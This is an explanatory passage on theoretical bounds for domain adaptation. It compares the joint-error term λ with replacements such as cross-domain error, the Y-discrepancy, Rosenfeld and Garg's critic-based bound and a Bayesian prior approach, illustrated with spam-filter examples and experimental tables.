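Here an example is an input with its label. The number β is the largest ratio of an example's target probability to its source probability, among examples the source can produce, and η is the probability that the target produces an example the source never does. The bound holds because shared mistakes on examples the source can produce are at most β times as common in the target, and all other examples contribute at most η.

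Under covariate shift, β and η depend only on the inputs, so a provider could in principle estimate them without target labels. In the first example with spam scores, current users' scores run from 0 to 10 and the new user's run from 2 to 12. A provider that assumed covariate shift would get β = 1 and η = 0.2. The true η is 0.3, because messages that score between 5 and 6 are spam for the current users and wanted mail for the new one. If the new user's mail had the same distribution as the current users' but she wanted exactly the messages they call spam, the provider would calculate η = 0, but the true value would be 1.

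### Errors of the labelling functions in each other's domain

*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* observes that the cross-domain error can replace λ:

min{ ε_T(f_S), ε_S(f_T) }

The first expression is the error of the source labelling rule on target data, and the second is the error of the target rule on source data. Suppose the labels have no noise. If f_S belongs to H, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, f_S) + ε_T(f_S)

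≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_T(f_S)

The first line is the triangle inequality on the target, with f_S between h and the target labels. The second applies Lemma 3 to the pair h and f_S, whose disagreement on the source is just the source error of h. If f_T belongs to H, Lemma 3 can come first and the triangle inequality second, this time on the source:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

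≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(f_T) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

The original proof needs two triangle inequalities because h* can err in both domains, and each inequality adds one of h*'s errors to the bound. Each of these proofs instead uses a labelling function, which makes no errors in its own domain, so it needs only one triangle inequality.

Without noise, the new term is the label difference from the crude bound with total variation, now used with the HΔH-divergence. Under covariate shift it is 0. The bound requires the labelling function to belong to H. In the example with alternating points and target labels of 1, one rule can label both domains, so the cross-domain error is 0, and half the divergence is 0.01. The classifier that always outputs 0 has no source error, so the formula would limit its target error to 0.01, but its actual target error is 1. The formula fails because no threshold classifier gives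 the true labels.

If f_S lies outside H, the proof can be repaired by replacing f_S with a classifier g in H, which adds ε_S(g, f_S) + ε_T(g, f_S) to the bound. The smallest value of that sum over all g in H is the joint error of a problem in which f_S labels both domains, so the bound again contains a version of λ.

When the condition holds and the labels have no noise, the replacement is never tighter than the original. If f_S belongs to H, it is one of the classifiers in the minimum that defines λ, and its combined error is ε_T(f_S), so λ ≤ ε_T(f_S). The same argument gives λ ≤ ε_S(f_T) when f_T belongs to H. With noisy labels, the replacement can be tighter. For example, if the domains are identical and the labels have 10% noise, the rule that gives the more probable label has a target error of 0.1, while λ is 0.2.

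Like the label difference, the cross-domain error requires both domains' labels for the same messages, whereas λ does not. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* keeps λ in its theorems to be consistent with an earlier framework. It adds that replacing λ with its value on the samples, as that framework did, has no clear advantage because the target sample has no labels either.

### The largest difference between source and target error

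The Y-discrepancy, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a 2012 paper by Mohri and Muñoz Medina on drifting distributions, uses the labels directly:

disc_Y = sup_{h∈H} |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)|

It follows immediately that, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + disc_Y

The bound has no joint-error term λ because its divergence already includes any conflict between the source and target labels. The discrepancy distance, which extends ½ d_HΔH to other losses, compares classifiers only with each other, so bounds that use it still need a separate label term.

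Applying the original bound in both directions shows that disc_Y ≤ ½ d_HΔH + λ, so the bound with disc_Y is never looser. In the first example with spam scores, no threshold's error differs between the domains by more than 0.1. For the filter that the provider trains on source data, the new bound is 0.1, which equals the filter's true target error, while the original bound is 0.3. If H contains the negation of each of its members, disc_Y is the smallest number that can be added to the source error to bound the target error of every classifier in H. The original bound replaces disc_Y with an upper estimate, ½ d_HΔH + λ, in which unlabelled data can determine the first term but not the second.

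Computing disc_Y requires enough target labels to measure the error of every classifier in H at once, and a provider with that many labels would train on them instead.

The Y-discrepancy is also symmetric. In the circle example, where transfer is easy in one direction and hard in the other, Dong and colleagues find that it equals ½ in both directions.

### A critic in place of the true labels

Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic h′ described earlier to maximize its disagreement discrepancy with a classifier h, defined as

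Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

If the true labelling function y* takes the place of h′, the two disagreement rates are the errors of h, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

This is an identity, but Δ(h, y*) is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic's Δ(h, h′). The resulting bound holds if

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

The hypothesis h must score at least as badly against the critic as against the true labels. The true labeling function need not belong to H.

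A joint classifier with no errors would be enough to ensure this for the best critic. For any h in H, the triangle inequality gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + max_{h′∈H} Δ(h, h′) + λ

If λ = 0, the assumption therefore holds for the best critic in H. It can also hold when λ is large. For example, if the domains are identical and the labels are noisy, Δ is 0 for the true labels and for every critic, whatever λ is. The assumption fails for a user who receives the same mail as everyone else but wants the messages that everyone else calls spam. Δ is still 0 for every critic, but it is close to 1 for the true labels if the filter works well for everyone else.

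Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the bound does not derive low target error from a weaker fact about the domains. They defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels in response to h. The critic is chosen to give the worst labelling for h that it can express, and they consider it unlikely that the true labels would be worse still. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source implies a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true rule. As evidence that simple rules are enough, they cite earlier findings that a linear classifier on a network's existing features can often do well after a shift.

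The experiments tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The critic was a linear classifier that used either the network's features or its logits, which are the network's scores for each class. The table shows how often the bound was at least the true error, and the average distance between the two.

| Critic's inputs | Bound held, other training | Average distance | Bound held, adversarial training | Average distance |
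|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Logits | 98.9% | 0.15 | 75% | 0.09 |

The bound from critics on features was never violated, but it exceeded the true error by 0.28 on average, so a classifier with a true error of 0.2 would typically have a bound near 0.5. Logits give critics less freedom, which makes the bound tighter and easier to violate. Part of the gap is the allowance for sampling error, which is at least 0.18 for some test sets because they have only 68 images.

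The critic responds to differences between shifts that a fixed safety margin misses. To check whether a constant margin would do as well, Rosenfeld and Garg added one to a method that estimates target error from the fraction of inputs on which the network's confidence is low. They chose the margin on all but one dataset and tested it on the remaining one. With a margin meant to cover 95% of shifts, the average distance was again 0.15 and the estimate was high enough in 94.4% of cases. When the estimate was too low, however, it fell short by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.001 for the critic on logits.

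The failures with adversarial training occur because it removes the features needed to tell the domains apart. A critic with a large Δ can serve as a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, since inputs on which it disagrees with h are likely to come from the target. Removing those features therefore keeps Δ small for every critic, whether or not the true error falls. The extreme case is the shift map in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, which makes the two feature distributions identical, so every critic has Δ = 0 and the bound is 0 for a classifier that is wrong on the whole target.

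A bound can hold even when its assumption is false, because the sampling allowance may cover the violation. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore used the target labels to count the shifts for which they could confirm the assumption with near certainty. With 5,000 examples per domain, this requires the observed target error to be at least 0.105 below the estimate without its allowance. They left out both adversarial training and any test set with fewer than 500 examples. They could confirm the assumption for 55.7% of the remaining shifts with features and for 25.7% with logits. In the other cases, the assumption may or may not hold.

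Unlabelled data can give some evidence about one part of the assumption. As Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critics to fewer directions of the feature space, the bounds shrank and eventually failed. At about the same point, the critics began to learn slowly and unevenly. A score based on how steadily a critic reaches agreement with h on the source was roughly proportional to the tightness of the bound. The score can therefore indicate that the critics are too restricted, but it cannot detect unusual target labels because its calculation does not use them.

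### Averaging over tasks

Dong and colleagues assume that nature draws the whole task at random: the source distribution, the target distribution and one labelling function for both. The learner knows the probability distribution of tasks, called the prior, but not which task it has. After seeing the data, it can calculate the posterior probability of each labelling function, and from this the probability p(x) that a target input x has the label 1. The optimal learner gives each input its more probable label. On average over the tasks that fit the data, its target error is

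e* = E_{x∼D_T} min{ p(x), 1 − p(x) }

No bound is necessary here, because the prior determines the expected error exactly. As a measure of difficulty, Dong and colleagues propose the posterior target label uncertainty U, the average entropy of the label of a target input. The entropy is 0 bits when p(x) is 0 or 1, and 1 bit when p(x) is ½. With two labels, the average error e of any learner satisfies

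e ≥ ¼U² + e*²

A high U therefore means that every learner has a substantial average error. A low U does not protect a learner that ignores the posterior. For the optimal learner there is also an upper limit, e* ≤ ½U, because min{p, 1 − p} is never more than half the entropy. In the hard direction of the earlier circle example, where e* = 0.25, U is 0.72 bits, so the limits are 0.19 and 0.36. (The paper gives U as 0.5, which is the same quantity in natural-logarithm units.)

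Their Example 4 shows how much a prior can help. The source is uniform on the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The target is uniform on the segment from (1, c − 1) to (1, c + 1), where c can be any number. The true boundary is the line through the origin and (1, c), the midpoint of the target segment. Either side of the line may have label 1. H contains all the classifiers that such lines can produce.

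All these lines cross the source at the origin, so the source labels do not determine the slope. Two lines with different slopes can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1, its maximum. The joint error λ is 0, but the bound for any classifier with no source errors is still 1.

The optimal learner nevertheless makes no errors. It finds the middle of the target segment from the unlabelled target inputs, which gives it the slope. It then uses a single source label, from any point except the origin, to determine which side has the label 1. With 1,000 target inputs, taking their average as the middle gives a target error of at most 0.043 with 95% probability.

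This success depends entirely on the prior, which contains only tasks whose boundary passes through the middle of the target. If the boundary instead crossed the target segment at a uniformly random point, the source labels and unlabelled target inputs would be the same. The optimal learner would still draw its line through the middle, but its average error would be 0.25, and U would be 0.72 bits.

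A low expected error can also hide a severe risk. In an earlier example, current users' scores stop at 10 and 80% of the new user's mail scores above 10. Suppose the prior gives 95% probability to the rule that all mail scoring above 5 is spam, and 5% to the rule that only mail scoring from 5 to 10 is spam. The current users' labels fit both rules, so the data leave these probabilities unchanged. The optimal filter treats everything above 5 as spam and has an expected error of 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04, but its actual error for this user is 0 if the first rule is true and 0.8 if the second is.

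Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify a prior precisely, but they expect it to be possible in some cases, such as when related graphical models describe the two domains.

### Comparing the assumptions

The next table gives the values of four of the bounds for one classifier in each of five examples. In the example with different thresholds, the classifier's threshold is 0.4. The critic is the best one in H, and all values exclude sampling error.

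| Example | Actual target error | With λ | With cross-domain error | With Y-discrepancy | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam scores, source-trained filter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Same inputs, thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (fails) |
| Identical domains, 10% noise, best classifier | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alternating points, target labels 1, classifier always 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (fails) | 1 | 0.01 (fails) |
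| Dong and colleagues' Example 4, true classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bounds with λ and the Y-discrepancy never fail, but each includes a quantity that can't be measured without target labels. The bound with the critic is the only one that needs just the provider's data, but it fails in two of the five examples.

Replacing λ cannot give an accurate source classifier in H a useful guarantee when λ is large. Suppose a bound guarantees that a filter in H with a source error of 0.04 has a target error of at most 0.10. Then λ is at most 0.14, because λ is the smallest sum of source and target error among the classifiers in H. Any assumption strong enough to give such a guarantee therefore implies that λ is small. A replacement can still tighten the bound or state the assumption in a form that is easier to judge.

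Assuming a small Y-discrepancy is close to assuming a small λ. If h_S* is the best source classifier, then λ ≤ 2ε_S(h_S*) + disc_Y, so a small Y-discrepancy and a good source classifier together imply a small λ. The critic assumption amounts to assuming the conclusion for a single classifier. A small λ_ρ means that two random classifiers are both wrong on the same example about as often in one domain as in the other, which seems no easier to judge than λ.

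Unlabelled data can test parts of the other assumptions. They can show whether the source covers the target, which the bound with β and η requires. They can also refute what a prior implies about the inputs. In Example 4, target points that do not form a segment of length 2 would rule out the prior. But unlabelled data cannot test covariate shift where the source has no inputs, or the prior's link between the position of the target and the slope of the boundary. The impossibility argument shows that no test without target labels can distinguish two labellings that fit the same data.

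The cross-domain error has a different advantage in that it separates two questions that λ combines: whether people in the two domains would label the same input alike, and whether H contains their rule. Someone who knows email can judge the first, and a small experiment could check it. If the new user and a current user agreed on all of 150 random messages from her mailbox, we could be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 2% of her mail. Her 150 labels would also test the filter directly. The second question remains open, because source labels show how well H fits the rule only on source inputs.

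The available evidence for the critic assumption, and for a prior, comes from experience with other tasks. A provider with labels from many earlier users could treat each of them in turn as the new user and count how often the critic's bound held. That count is informative only if the next user resembles the earlier ones and the training method stays the same. The training method matters because adversarial training made the bound fail much more often for critics on logits.
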